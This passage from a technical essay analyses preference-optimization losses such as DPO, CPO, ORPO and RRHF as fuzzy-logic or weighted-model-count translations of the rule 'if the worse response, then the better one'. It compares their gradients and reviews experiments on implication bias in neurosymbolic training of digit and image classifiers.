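van Krieken and colleagues connect these pushes with two classical inferences. *Modus ponens* infers w from l → w and l, which corresponds to raising w. *Modus tollens* infers "not l" from l → w and "not w", which corresponds to lowering l. Their example is the rule that all ravens are black. If an image classifier reports a raven that is not black, either it got the colour wrong or the object was not a raven. Most objects in the world are neither ravens nor black, so on statistical grounds *modus tollens* is usually the right correction, and a logic that cannot make it is at a disadvantage. They therefore expected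 the Gödel R-implication to perform poorly, and it did when they trained classifiers of handwritten digits.

That argument does not directly apply to preference pairs. It relies on knowing that non-ravens are common, and a preference label gives no comparable information. The label marks one answer about brake fluid as better than the other, but both may be good or both bad. The data therefore does not determine whether training should raise one response or lower the other, and that choice comes with the logic.

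T can be turned into a loss by minimizing either −log T or 1 − T, the degree to which the formula is false. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (2019) discusses the second option, which makes sense logically, but questions whether it suits learning, since supervised deep learning uses quite different losses. For the product R-implication, the choice has a large effect. With 1 − T, the derivatives by log w and log l are −w/l and +w/l, or −0.5 and +0.5 in the example. If the dispreferred response is ten times as probable as the preferred one, they shrink to −0.1 and +0.1, so the pairs in the worst order get the weakest correction. With −log T, the derivatives are −1 and +1 in both cases.

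RRHF's constant coefficient also has a drawback. It pushes equally hard on slightly and badly misordered pairs, whereas DPO weights each pair by σ(−βm). *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) argues that the constant weight may be too large and reduce the worse response's score more than is warranted. It cites the original RRHF work, where multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 significantly impaired the model.

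### Losses that fall silent

Researchers who study fuzzy losses look for two problems, vanishing derivatives and single-passing functions. Van Krieken and colleagues say a derivative vanishes if it is zero over a whole range of inputs, so learning gets no signal there. They call a function single-passing if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero derivative at any point.

The product R, Łukasiewicz and Gödel R losses are all zero whenever l ≤ w, which covers half of all possible combinations of l and w. For a classifier, this can waste information. If the classifier gives "raven" 0.499 and "black" 0.5, it is very unsure about both, but the rule provides no training signal. For a preference pair, the loss is zero when the model already gives the better response at least as much probability as the worse one, so stopping there is easier to defend. However, because the loss is already zero at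 a tie, it never trains the model to make the better response strictly more probable.

Both Gödel losses are single-passing. With the S-implication, the larger of 1 − l and w determines which input gets the signal. The loss lowers the probability of the dispreferred response when w + l is below 1 and raises that of the preferred response when w + l is above 1. Without length normalization, w + l cannot exceed 1, because two different complete responses to the same prompt are mutually exclusive. The Gödel S loss then effectively never raises the probability of the preferred response.

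One remedy is to smooth the maximum. *logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) computes fuzzy formulas entirely in log space and replaces the maximum with LogMeanExp, which gives every input some gradient. A parameter controls how closely LogMeanExp follows the true maximum. With that parameter set to 1, the loss for "not l, or w" is −log[(1 − l + w)/2]. The 2 only adds a constant, so this loss has the same gradient as the Łukasiewicz loss where l > w. Unlike the Łukasiewicz loss, it still has a nonzero gradient once w exceeds l.

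The logic also matters when we combine pairs. Preference losses average over the dataset, which corresponds to joining the pairs with the product "and". The Gödel "and" would take the minimum, so only the worst pair in a batch would have any effect. The Łukasiewicz "and" of n statements adds their degrees, subtracts n − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. In the example, the rule has a Łukasiewicz degree of 0.8, so joining five such pairs gives 5 × 0.8 − 4 = 0. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this "and" has a nonzero derivative for only 1/n! of possible inputs, or 1 in 120 for five pairs. Łukasiewicz logic therefore works for the rule only if another logic joins the pairs.

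### Very small probabilities

Probabilities like 0.2 and 0.4 are realistic only with length normalization. The next table repeats the calculation with unnormalized probabilities, w = e^−60 and l = e^−58. The dispreferred response is still more probable, now by a factor of about 7.4.

| Logic | Loss | Derivative by log w | Derivative by log l |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMC with CPO's constraints | 2.13 | −0.88 | +0.88 |
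| Product S | 6 × 10^−26 | −6 × 10^−52 | +6 × 10^−26 |
| Product R | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 6 × 10^−26 | −9 × 10^−27 | +6 × 10^−26 |
| Gödel R | 60 | −1 | 0 |
| Gödel S | 6 × 10^−26 | 0 | +6 × 10^−26 |

The product S, Łukasiewicz and Gödel S losses are almost perfectly flat. Under these logics, "if l then w" is already almost completely true when l is close to zero, whatever w is, so training has almost nothing left to improve. CPO and RRHF keep their gradients because they depend on w/l, which stays the same if we divide both probabilities by the same number. The Gödel R loss has no ratio but also keeps its gradient, because its truth degree is w whenever the pair is out of order, and the logarithm makes that a large loss.

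Raising the learning rate would not fix the flat losses, because their gradients are roughly proportional to l and so vary from pair to pair. A dispreferred response with a log-probability of −28 would get e^30, or about 10^13, times the gradient of one at −58. Short responses would dominate training, and a learning rate large enough for long responses would be far too large for short ones.

The fuzzy-logic literature usually differentiates with respect to the truth degree itself, which makes this flatness easy to miss. The product S-implication then has a derivative of 1 with respect to "not l" when both inputs are zero, and van Krieken and colleagues worry that such cases contribute too much of the total gradient. But a change in log l changes l only in proportion to l, so the derivative with respect to log l is multiplied by roughly 10^−25. The product S-implication doesn't vanish by their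 definition, because its derivative is never exactly zero over a range, but for whole responses its derivative with respect to log l is practically zero.

The same change of scale removes one of their objections to the product R-implication. They find its derivative unhelpful because it grows without limit as the "if" part approaches zero. With "raven" at 0.1 and "black" at 0, for example, the derivative with respect to "black" is 10. The derivative of log T with respect to log w is −1 at any scale.

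Length normalization has a larger effect on the flat losses than on RRHF. If both responses in the table have 60 tokens, their normalized probabilities are about 0.37 and 0.38, and the derivatives of product S with respect to the normalized log-probabilities are −0.18 and +0.32. Richardson and colleagues normalized in all their experiments. Without normalization, unCPO would have had almost no gradient from responses of that length.

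### DPO at the start of training

DPO's core formula is "if r_w and l, then r_l and w". Under product logic with the R-implication, Richardson and colleagues obtain

T = min(1, (r_l w) / (r_w l))

The negative logarithm of this is max(0, −m), where m is the DPO margin. This loss has been described as a perceptron-style version of DPO, because the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, corrects a model only when it makes a mistake.

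At the start of training, w = r_w and l = r_l, so the margin is zero and the "if" and "then" parts of the formula have the same degree of truth, a. This loss is also zero, as it is with any R-implication. Every R-implication assigns degree 1 to "if a then a", while S-implications generally do not, as van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) explain in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*. For this formula, the product S-implication gives 1 − a + a². With w = 0.2 and l = 0.4, a is 0.08 and the loss is about 0.08. For unnormalized responses, a is so small that the S-implication loss is also practically zero.

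A zero loss is a problem here because the model has not learned anything yet. The function max(0, −m) has a corner at m = 0, where its slope changes from −1 for negative m to 0 for positive m. Software commonly assigns slope 0 to such a corner, so no training step changes the model. If something else changes it, such as an added cross-entropy term, the loss only has an effect on pairs whose margin has become negative. A pair that the reference model ranks wrongly can stay that way, because the trained model only has to do no worse than the reference.

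The usual preference losses avoid this. As listed in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), DPO uses −log σ(z) and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), where z is the scaled margin. At z = 0 the losses are 0.69 and 1, with slopes of −0.5 and −1, so both provide a training signal from the first step. SLiC differs from the perceptron form only in requiring a margin of 1, which the formula l → w does not require. A margin was also considered for RRHF but left out, because results were good without it and tuning it took time. RRHF can still start learning without one because it compares the two responses directly, and some pairs will be in the wrong order at the outset.

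### Rewriting the rule

The rule l → w is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if the preferred response is not valid, neither is the dispreferred one". The table compares their truth degrees at w = 0.2 and l = 0.4.

| Logic | l → w | not w → not l |
|---|---|---|
| WMC of the rule | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Product S | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gödel S | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product R | 0.50 | 0.75 |
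| Gödel R | 0.20 | 0.60 |

For the Gödel R-implication, replacing l → w with its contrapositive changes the loss from −log w to −log(1 − l), so the loss only lowers the dispreferred response instead of only raising the preferred one. For the product R-implication, the loss changes from log l − log w to log(1 − w) − log(1 − l). The derivatives change from −1 and +1 to −0.25 and +0.67, and for the unnormalized responses above they are almost zero. Starting from l → w therefore gives RRHF, while starting from the contrapositive gives a loss that is useless for long responses.

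Fuzzy logic behaves like this because it computes T step by step from the connectives as written. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) notes that the truth degree depends on a statement's syntax, so semantically equivalent statements can receive different values. Contraposition doesn't change the value of S-implications or the Łukasiewicz implication, but other rewritings do. ORPO's formula before simplification, "if l and not w, then w and not l", is equivalent to l → w, yet its product S degree is 0.72, while that of l → w is 0.68. In Łukasiewicz logic, replacing w with "w or w" raises the degree of l → w from 0.8 to 1, so the rule appears fully satisfied.

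Medina Grespan and colleagues measure how far each logic departs from classical logic by averaging the truth degree of a tautology (a formula that is always true in classical logic) over all possible inputs, with 1 as a perfect score. For "P is equivalent to (P and P)", the averages are 0.50 for product logic with R-implication, 0.69 for product logic with S-implication, and 0.75 for both Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic with S-implication.

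*From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) partly explains why researchers accept this. Work that combines logic with learning often starts from ordinary true-or-false rules and uses fuzzy logic because its functions are easy to compute and differentiate, rather than to model vagueness. According to the survey, optimizing the fuzzy version by gradient descent can lead to unexpected behaviour.

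Equivalent formulas have the same weighted model count because they are true in the same rows of the truth table. Richardson and colleagues can therefore simplify a formula without changing its loss.

Simplifying a formula can badly distort its fuzzy loss. In classical logic, the core formula of DPO is equivalent to the two simpler rules given earlier. Suppose that training lowers w from e^−60 to e^−62 while l stays at e^−58. The margin is −2, and the product R loss for the original formula is 2. The first simpler rule, "if r_w and l, then w", has degree w/(r_w l), which is e^56 here and is capped at 1. The second rule, "if r_w and not r_l, then not l", also has degree 1. The fuzzy loss of the simplified formula is therefore zero, even though the preferred response has become less probable and the dispreferred one has not.

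## Whether a loss has one logic or several

The rule l → w yields CPO under weighted model counting and RRHF under product fuzzy logic, so we cannot tell from the rule alone which logic a loss uses. Richardson and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that "all preference loss functions have an internal logic" and set out to recover it. Their proofs show that a translation reproduces the loss, but they do not rule out other translations, and CPO has at least one other that is arguably simpler.

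### One draw instead of two facts

Weighted model counting treats "y_w is valid" and "y_l is valid" as separate facts that can both be true. Without length normalization, however, w and l are the chances that the model produces exactly those responses when it samples once. A single draw then has three possible outcomes: y_w with probability w, y_l with probability l, and anything else with probability 1 − w − l. If we learn that the draw was one of the two, the chance that it was y_w is

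P(y_w | y_w or y_l) = w / (w + l)

The negative logarithm of this is the CPO loss with β = 1. For w = 0.3 and l = 0.4 it is −log(0.3/0.7), or about 0.85, as before. Here 0.3/0.7 is an ordinary conditional probability, and the additive constraint is no longer needed. In the earlier truth table the same ratio was not the probability of any event, because CPO counted the both-true row twice.

The two readings differ in the probability q they assign to both responses being valid. The row where only y_w is valid has probability w − q, and the row where only y_l is valid has probability l − q. Given that exactly one response is valid, the probability that it is y_w is (w − q)/(w + l − 2q).

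| Assumption about the two responses | q | Chance that y_w is the valid one | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0 | 0.43 | CPO |
| They are independent | lw = 0.12 | 0.39 | ORPO |
| They tend to be valid together | 0.20 (for example) | 0.33 | neither |

So the sentence "given that exactly one of the two is valid, it is the preferred one" describes CPO if the responses exclude each other and ORPO if they are independent. The difference between CPO and ORPO can equally be described as a difference between two constraints or between two assumptions about probability.

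Nothing in a preference pair supports the assumption that the two answers' validity is independent. Both answers about brake fluid deny that it will kill you, so a model that accepts one probably accepts the other, which would put q above lw. ORPO's formula would then give the wrong loss, since it is right only when q = lw. CPO is unaffected because its top count is the total weight of the rows where y_w is valid, which is w for any q, and its bottom count is likewise always l.

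The semantic loss of the plain rule l → w also changes. A single draw that gives y_l cannot also give y_w, so the rule holds only when the draw is not y_l. The loss becomes −log(1 − l), which no longer depends on the probability of the preferred response. In the example it is 0.51, compared with 0.33 under independence.

DPO has a reading of this kind too. Suppose the trained model and the reference model each draw one response, and one draw is y_w and the other y_l. The chance that y_w came from the trained model is

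w r_l / (w r_l + l r_w)

which equals σ(m), so its negative logarithm is the DPO loss with β = 1. This makes it look less odd that DPO leaves out the case where both models accept only the better answer. In terms of draws, both models have then produced y_w, and the comparison has nothing to work with.

The single-draw reading doesn't work with length normalization, because normalized probabilities do not add up to 1 over all responses. Two of them might be 0.6 and 0.7, which would leave a negative probability for everything else. The reading in terms of independent facts allows these values, since each fact can have any probability between 0 and 1. The single-draw reading therefore suits CPO as published, without normalization, and the independent-facts reading suits the normalized version that Richardson and colleagues trained.

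### Models of the judge

The expression w/(w + l) is also the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge chooses a response with score log w over one with score log l. This reading involves no logic, since it describes the judge's choice and not which responses the model treats as valid.

The judge can also be modelled without Bradley-Terry. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split a preference loss into two steps. A choice model turns the margin into the probability that a judge picks the preferred response, and a penalty scores that probability. Training uses only the combined result, so a different penalty can compensate for a different choice model. They prove that for any strictly increasing choice model and any loss that falls strictly as the margin grows, there is a penalty that produces that loss. The penalty is always part of a proper loss, meaning one whose expected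 value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

When judges disagree about the same pair, this leaves less freedom than it seems to. If 80 percent of them prefer A to B, the average logistic loss is lowest at a scaled margin of log 4, or about 1.39, whichever choice model we assume. Bradley-Terry converts 1.39 back into 80 percent, but a choice model based on the normal distribution converts it into 92 percent. The proper loss in the theorem can penalize the labels "A is better" and "B is better" differently, whereas DPO uses the same function for both. The logistic loss therefore has a special connection to Bradley-Terry, for statistical rather than logical reasons.

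The choice models of Zhou and colleagues also allow a judge to abstain, which gives a second interpretation of γ, the fixed number that SimPO subtracts. The judge picks a response with probability σ(d − γ), where d is that response's score minus the other's. If γ is 1 and the scores are equal, the judge picks each response 27 percent of the time and abstains the other 46 percent. Unlike the imaginary reference model of Richardson and colleagues, this interpretation still works when the data contain A over B, B over C and A over C.

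### What the translation leaves out

The preference structures match semantic loss exactly only when β is 1. Any other β raises the ratio of the two counts to the power β. With β = 2, the CPO expression becomes w²/(w² + l²), which is the chance that two draws were both y_w, given that they were both y_w or both y_l. With β = 0.1, the expression can't be read this way because 0.1 is not a whole number of draws.

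For CPO and DPO, we can avoid this problem by raising each probability to the power β before counting, because (w/l)^β equals w^β/l^β. The weights are then no longer the model's probabilities. This method fails for ORPO because (1 − l)^β does not generally equal 1 − l^β. With β = 2 and the usual example, the ORPO ratio is 0.41, but counting with squared probabilities gives 0.52. The problem does not arise in ORPO as published, which has β = 1.

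Changes of this sort can affect results. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* reports that adding β and a separate supervised stage raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for another method, ASFT. These figures do not separate the effects of the two changes, but neither change would alter ORPO's formula.

The formula also does not determine which function turns the log ratio into a loss. Richardson and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that replacing the logistic function with a squared one turns DPO into IPO, and replacing it with a hinge function turns CPO into SLiC, without changing the preference structure. The table shows the slopes of the three functions at two values of the scaled log ratio z.

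| Function | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, −log σ(z) | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 |
| Squared, (z − 1)² | −2 | +4 |

The logistic, hinge and squared losses all push the two responses apart at first. At a margin of z = 3, the logistic loss still pushes them apart slightly, the hinge loss has stopped, and the squared loss pulls them back together. DPO uses the logistic loss and IPO uses the squared loss, so they have opposite effects on a pair that is already well separated, even though they share the same logical formula.

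*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) classifies losses by this function, which it calls f. It approximates a smooth loss near a margin of zero with two terms, one that widens the margin and one that holds the model near the reference. The strength of the second term relative to the first is β|f''(0)/f'(0)|. The fraction is 1/2 for DPO's logistic function and 1 for IPO's squared one, so DPO needs about twice the β of IPO to stay equally close to the reference.

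They tested this on summarization, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best with β near 1, and most of the other losses did best with β near 10, but all of them reached similar best results. This somewhat supports ignoring f when comparing losses, provided β is tuned for each one.

Leaving out the cross-entropy term is harder to justify. The published CPO and ORPO losses include this term, which penalizes the model for the both-false row, but the formulas translated from those losses ignore that row. Richardson and colleagues themselves trained with a cross-entropy term and found that weights of around 0.01 and 0.1 worked best.

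Length normalization is part of the definitions of w and l. Zhou and colleagues derive it separately, by finding the single probability that best approximates all the token probabilities in a response. If Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the error, that probability is their geometric mean. Using the Itakura-Saito divergence instead leads to a correction that adds an amount for each token, but the logical formula stays the same.

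### Other ways to classify losses

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, asks whether two losses lead to the same ranking of responses when fully optimized. To compare them, Gaikwad reduces each loss to a standard form, which is possible if its margin is a difference between two scores, the weight of a pair depends only on the prompt, and the function applied to the margin is strictly monotone. Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms. Ten share DPO's form, including several that came from game theory.

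GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, fails the second condition. It samples a group of responses and rescales their rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation. In Gaikwad's example, two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 are 2.0 apart after rescaling if they are the whole group, but only about 0.9 apart if the group also includes two responses with lower rewards.

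Some of Gaikwad's classifications are doubtful. Gaikwad puts SimPO and ORPO in the same class, although SimPO uses length-normalized log-probabilities as scores and ORPO uses log-odds. Gaikwad also classes IPO as strictly monotone, although its squared loss falls and then rises. The table compares the three schemes on four pairs of losses, using Gaikwad's published classes.

| Losses | Preference structure | Function f | Gaikwad's class |
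|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | same | different | different |
| CPO and SLiC | same | different | different |
| CPO and ORPO | same rule, different constraints | same | different |
| ORPO and SimPO | different | same | same |

The logical scheme also covers unCPO and cCPO, which Gaikwad's cannot reduce. If three responses each have probability 0.5, the difference between any two of their scores would be zero. The log ratio in unCPO is log 3, or about 1.10, for every comparison, so it is not a difference between scores. The same is true of cCPO.

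### What the truth table establishes

Richardson and colleagues call their analysis "optimization agnostic". They intend the formula to describe which outcomes count as success, whatever procedure reaches them, and they present it as general because it covers several choices of f. This is a fair answer to the objections about β and f, because moving weight from the bottom count to the top count lowers the loss for any positive β and any f that falls as the log ratio rises. It does not answer the single-draw reading, in which the possible outcomes are different.

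If we read the two statements as independent facts, though, CPO has exactly one truth table over them. Any pair of counts with the ratio w/l must be w and l multiplied by a common factor. That factor cannot contain w or l, because a weighted model count never contains w² or l², so it must be a constant. Since each row enters a count either once or not at all, the constant must be 1.

Some entries in the table also hold under the other readings. CPO ignores the both-false row if the responses are independent facts, and it ignores a draw that gives neither response. The Bradley-Terry reading has no such outcome, but halving both w and l still leaves the loss unchanged. DPO has the same property, which *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls likelihood underdetermination. The both-true row depends more on the reading, since CPO counts it on both sides under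 independence and it cannot occur in a single draw.

Under both logical readings, by contrast, the plain rule l → w rewards a model for accepting neither response. In a single draw with w = 0.3 and l = 0.4, the rule holds with probability 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from the outcome "neither".

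## Experiments that vary the logic while training on constraints

Whether gradient descent leads a model to accept neither response depends on the data as well as the loss, so finding out requires experiments. Most of the relevant experiments train image classifiers on logical rules. With images, the experimenter knows which statements are true and can check whether each correction went in the right direction.

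### Handwritten digits with few labels

van Krieken and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, but kept the labels for only 1 percent of the images. Logical rules had to make up for the missing labels. The network also learned to judge whether two images x and y show the same digit, and the rules linked this judgement to the digits themselves:

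- If x is a zero and y is a zero, they show the same digit.
- If x is a zero and shows the same digit as y, then y is a zero.
- If x shows the same digit as y, then y shows the same digit as x.

The first two rules had versions for all ten digits. The loss was the cross-entropy on labelled images plus a logic term computed on unlabelled ones. Without the logic term, the network classified 95.2 ± 0.2 percent of test images correctly, so a logic is useful here only if it beats that figure. The table shows the accuracy when a single logic supplied all the connectives.

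| Logic | With S-implication | With R-implication |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 96.5 | 94.8 |
| Gödel | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 94.9 |

Only product logic with the S-implication clearly beat the baseline, removing about a quarter of the errors. The other results are close enough to the baseline's 95.2 that the rules may have made no difference.

However, these runs also differed in the weight of the logic term, which was 10 for product logic and 1 for the others. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) reports that learning with differentiable logics adds a hyperparameter that is hard to tune and strongly affects how well each logic works. Each logic also uses its own "and" to join the rule across many pairs of images, and the Gödel and Łukasiewicz versions pass on very little gradient.

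### Ravens and the "if" part

The earlier example of the raven that is not black helps explain the product results. Besides correcting either the colour or the species, van Krieken and colleagues consider distrusting both reports or accepting the bird as an exception, since white ravens exist. Without labels, the report doesn't show whether the object is an exception, and the best guess is still usually that it is not a raven. That correction lowers the antecedent (the "if" part) and leaves the consequent (the "then" part) unchanged.

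The digit rules are just as lopsided. If all ten digits are equally common, a random pair of images shows two zeros 1 time in 100 and two different digits 90 times in 100. For the rule "if both are zeros, they show the same digit", the pairs of different digits correspond to the objects that are neither ravens nor black. With the product S-implication, about 8 percent of the gradient went to consequents, and the other 92 percent lowered antecedents.

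This would happen even with a perfect classifier. When the loss is −log T, a pair that makes both parts of the rule true still produces a push of size 1 on the consequent, and a pair that makes both false produces a push of size 1 on the antecedent. For the rule about zeros, there would be 90 pushes on antecedents for each push on a consequent, so the consequent's share would be about 1 percent. The measured share covers all the rules, comes from an imperfect classifier, and includes pairs that match an image with itself, which are common in small batches.

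Lowering an antecedent makes a rule vacuously true, but this is a mistake only if the antecedent is actually true. Van Krieken and colleagues checked this against labels withheld from training. With the product S-implication, 99 percent of the gradient on antecedents went to ones that were false, and 72 percent of the gradient on consequents went to ones that were true. Random updates would be correct about 10 percent of the time for consequents and up to 99 percent for antecedents, so only the consequent figure is impressive. With the product R-implication, 62 percent of the gradient went to consequents, and only 4 percent of that was correct, which is worse than chance.

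These figures describe the gradients during training, not how many rules the finished network satisfied vacuously. That count would be hard to interpret, because even a perfect network satisfies the rule about zeros vacuously when the inputs are a three and a seven. The higher accuracy at least shows that the network did not satisfy the rules by ceasing to recognize digits.

### Changing one operator at a time

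In a more controlled set of runs, van Krieken and colleagues varied only the implication. They combined the pairs by adding the logarithms of the truth degrees, which is equivalent to using the product "and" with −log T as the loss.

| Implication | Accuracy | Gradient going to consequents | Correct part of that gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product S | 96.3 | 9% | 73% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0 | 50% | 7% |
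| Gödel S | 95.7 | 8% | 82% |
| Product R | 93.6 | 99% | below 1% |
| Gödel R | 90.5 | 100% | 5% |

Here the product and Gödel R-implications do real damage. Training on the rules with either of them was worse than ignoring the rules.

The Łukasiewicz and Gödel R-implications have the same slope with respect to the consequent, but the Gödel R-implication never lowers the antecedent. Van Krieken and colleagues take the 5.5-point gap between them as a sign that training needs to be able to lower antecedents. That is plausible, but the logarithm adds another difference, because it divides each slope by the rule's truth degree. If the antecedent is at 0.1 and the consequent at 0.01, the rule's truth degree is 0.91 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.01 under the Gödel R-implication. After the division, the slope with respect to the consequent is about 1.1 for Łukasiewicz and 100 for Gödel. The Gödel R-implication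 may have done badly because it never lowers antecedents, because it raises false consequents so strongly, or both.

The way the pairs are joined mattered even more than the implication. With everything else fixed, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 86.6 percent when the Gödel minimum replaced the sum of logarithms, and to 78.2 percent when the Łukasiewicz "and" replaced it. When all three logics joined pairs the same way, using either the sum of logarithms or a method based on root-mean-square error, their accuracies were between 96.2 and 97.0 percent. Those runs used a different optimizer, but they suggest that Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic did poorly in the first comparison mainly because of how they combine pairs.

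The best logic also depends on the rule. In another task, the network had to learn which pairs of digits add up to nine, using a rule whose consequent was a long "or" (zero and nine, or one and eight, and so on). With the other operators fixed, the Łukasiewicz "and" and "or" gave 97.0 percent accuracy, while the product versions gave 20.3 percent.

No fuzzy logic has become the default since then. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extends a widely used framework for training networks on logical formulas, and still lets the user choose from a range of fuzzy logics. It also cites work that added operators based on uninorms, a generalization of t-norms, and improved results on several tasks.

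### When the consequent has no labels

Medina Grespan and colleagues also used MNIST, but their best results came from the product R-implication. They trained one network to recognize digits, a second to predict the last digit of the sum of two pictured digits, and a third to predict the last digit of their product. Only the digit network had labels. The other two learned entirely from rules such as "if x is a three and y is a four, the sum is seven", applied to 5,000 unlabelled pairs. The table gives the results with 1,000 labelled digits.

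| Logic | Digit accuracy | Accuracy on sums and products | Test pairs that fit the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product R | 96.3 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| Product S | 95.1 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Gödel S | 95.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.8 | 75.9 | 77.4 |

The reversal probably occurred because the sum and product networks appear only in the consequents, so lowering an antecedent does not train them. The antecedents come from a digit network that is right at least 95 percent of the time, so raising the consequent is usually correct, and the product R-implication does this more strongly than the S-implication. With 25,000 labels, the gap between the two implications on sums and products shrank from 11 points to less than 2 (91.8 and 90.1 percent), perhaps because the extra labels kept the rules from making the digit network less accurate.

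Medina Grespan and colleagues got still better results with a simpler method. They trained the digit network first, used its predictions to label the unlabelled pairs, and then trained the other two networks on those labels. With 5,000 labelled digits, this method reached 92.2 percent on sums and products, compared with 90.8 percent for joint training with the product R-implication. Because the method fixes the antecedent in advance, the loss contains no implication, and training cannot satisfy a rule by making its antecedent less true.

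These comparisons have weaknesses too. Gödel logic gave poor and unstable results unless training started from a network already trained with the product R-implication. The Łukasiewicz "and" gave almost no gradient at the start, so the researchers replaced it with a plain sum. When results varied a lot between runs, they did extra runs and averaged the best three, which overstates how well the less stable logics perform.

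The last column of the table measures whether the networks obeyed the rules, but it does not separate out vacuous cases, where a rule holds only because its antecedent is false. At test time, the rules taken together should never hold vacuously. The digit network chooses one digit for each image, so exactly one of the 100 rules about sums has a true antecedent, and the sum network must predict the sum that rule requires. During training, vacuous satisfaction is possible. If the digit network gave every digit a probability of 0.1, every antecedent would have a degree of truth of 0.01, and product logic with the S-implication would make every rule at least 99 percent true, whatever the sum network predicted.

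The same researchers also tested the logics on marking where phrases begin and end in text. The rules excluded impossible sequences, such as the start of a noun phrase followed by the continuation of a verb phrase. With a tenth of the training data, the rules raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 79.5 to 79.7 with the product S-implication and to 80.1 with the R-implication. Because the researchers also wrote the labels as logical formulas, Gödel logic was 9 points behind product logic before any rules were added, so the choice of "and" mattered far more than the choice of implication in this experiment.

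### Implication bias

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) gives the clearest case of a network satisfying a rule vacuously when it should not. Each data point had a colour and a shape, and the blue points were exactly the circles. The training data included labels for shape but not colour. He, Dai and Li started from a network that predicted the colours correctly and added a single rule, "if blue, then circle", using the product S-implication.

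After training, the network no longer predicted "blue" for any point. Most of the points were neither blue nor circular, and their small pushes against "blue" added up to more than the signal from the few points where the rule mattered. With the reverse rule, "if circle, then blue", the network even got shapes wrong, although it was trained on shape labels. He and colleagues could see from the predictions that the rules were being satisfied vacuously.

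They call this tendency implication bias. A logic loss has it if, for every antecedent close to zero, there is some value of the consequent at which lowering the antecedent further makes the rule truer. The product S, Gödel S and Łukasiewicz implications all have it. The Gödel R-implication does not, because it never lowers the antecedent. But it had the worst accuracy in the MNIST comparison above, so avoiding implication bias is not enough to make an implication useful.

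Their remedy leaves the implication as it is and gives less weight to pairs that already have a low loss. It comes in three versions:

- Hinge: ignore any loss below a threshold.
- L2: square every loss.
- L2 with hinge: square only the losses below the threshold.

Squaring the loss works because it multiplies the gradient by twice the original loss. He and colleagues use 1 − log₂(1 + T) as the loss instead of −log T. If the consequent is at 0, an antecedent of 0.05 gives a loss of about 0.04 and an antecedent of 0.9 gives about 0.86. Squaring multiplies the first gradient by about 0.07 and the second by about 1.7, so the case where the rule barely applies loses most of its influence.

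The main test used groups of four images that form a correct addition, such as 5 + 2 = 07, with 100 rules linking the first two images to the last two. The harder version used the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to represent the ten digits. The table shows accuracy with different numbers of labelled images per class.

| Loss | 8 labels per class | 1 label per class |
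|---|---|---|
| Product S | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Semantic loss | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| Corrected, hinge | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Corrected, L2 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Corrected, L2 with hinge | 81.4 | 83.2 |

The corrected losses use the same product S-implication as the first row, so the gain of more than 60 points comes from the reweighting. The gap between product S and semantic loss is harder to explain. Both give a single rule of this kind the same truth degree, so they have the same implication bias. The gap must come from something else, such as the outer function, the weight of the logic term or the way the implementation combines the 100 rules.

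He and colleagues report accuracy in this test, but not how far the antecedents fell. The 19 percent is what one would expect from vacuous satisfaction, but does not prove that this was the cause.

The correction made little difference on CIFAR-100, where the rules linked specific classes to broader ones ("if it is a shark, it is a fish"). With ten labels per class, the hinge version reached 45.6 percent, compared with 45.2 for training without rules and 44.5 for the uncorrected product S loss. He and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the rules, since knowing that an image shows a fish doesn't determine which kind of fish it is.

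Two other remedies have had limited success. One is to replace "if" with "if and only if", so that the network can no longer satisfy a rule just by making its antecedent false. In experiments by He and colleagues, this did not help when some rules were missing. For example, if the only rule about fish is that sharks are fish, the new version implies that all fish are sharks. The other remedy is the sigmoidal implication of van Krieken and colleagues, which bends the product S-implication into an S-shaped curve to weaken the gradient where both parts are nearly true or nearly false. On the same-digit task, it reached 97.3 percent with one optimizer, compared with 96.9 for the ordinary product S-implication, and the two tied at 96.3 with another. It still has implication bias, because the curve never reverses the direction of the gradient.

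### Why the ratio works for preferences

The product R-implication did badly on the same-digit task, but applied to l → w it gives the RRHF loss, max(0, log l − log w), which works for language models. The logarithm may explain the difference. The slope of c/a is steep when the antecedent a is small, and taking the logarithm removes this problem when training acts through log-probabilities.

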